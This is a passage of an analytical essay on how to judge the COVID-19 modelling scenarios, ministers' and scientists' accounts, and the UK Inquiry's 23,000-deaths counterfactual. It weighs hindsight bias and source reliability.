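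It is fairer to judge a scenario by whether its assumptions were reasonable and clearly presented than by whether it matched the outcome. Vallance told MPs that the September scenario was not a prediction, but then defended it by noting that the real numbers had come very close. By that reasoning, a miss ought to have counted against it.

Almost everyone who has described these decisions had a reputation to protect. Scientists who say ministers confused scenarios with forecasts are also defending themselves against the charge that their slides frightened people. Ministers who say the data left them no choice are defending an unpopular policy. Howdon and Heneghan published their check of the curves two days before the vote, and Heneghan had been informally advising Johnson against the mainstream view. Their check is still useful because others can repeat it from the published chart. Moss and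 colleagues were evaluating their own model, though they describe its failure on 8 July in detail.

Records from the time are less exposed to hindsight than later interviews. Whitty gave his hospital figures to MPs three days after the announcement, and Vallance wrote his notes long before the Inquiry began. But the notes record only Vallance's impression of what Johnson understood, and he told the Inquiry that he had written one entry, which called Johnson weak and indecisive, out of late-night frustration, according to BBC News. Nobody asked Johnson at the time how likely he thought deaths were to exceed 1,000 a day, which would have directly tested how he read the chart.

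Critics have accused the Inquiry of making the mistake that it attributes to ministers. It stated, based on a model, that a lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Heneghan and Jefferson objected that a hypothetical scenario cannot support such a definite claim. They are right that the figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how people would have behaved that week. It may still be the best available estimate, but a reader who sees only "23,000" cannot tell whether 10,000 or 40,000 were also consistent with the model.
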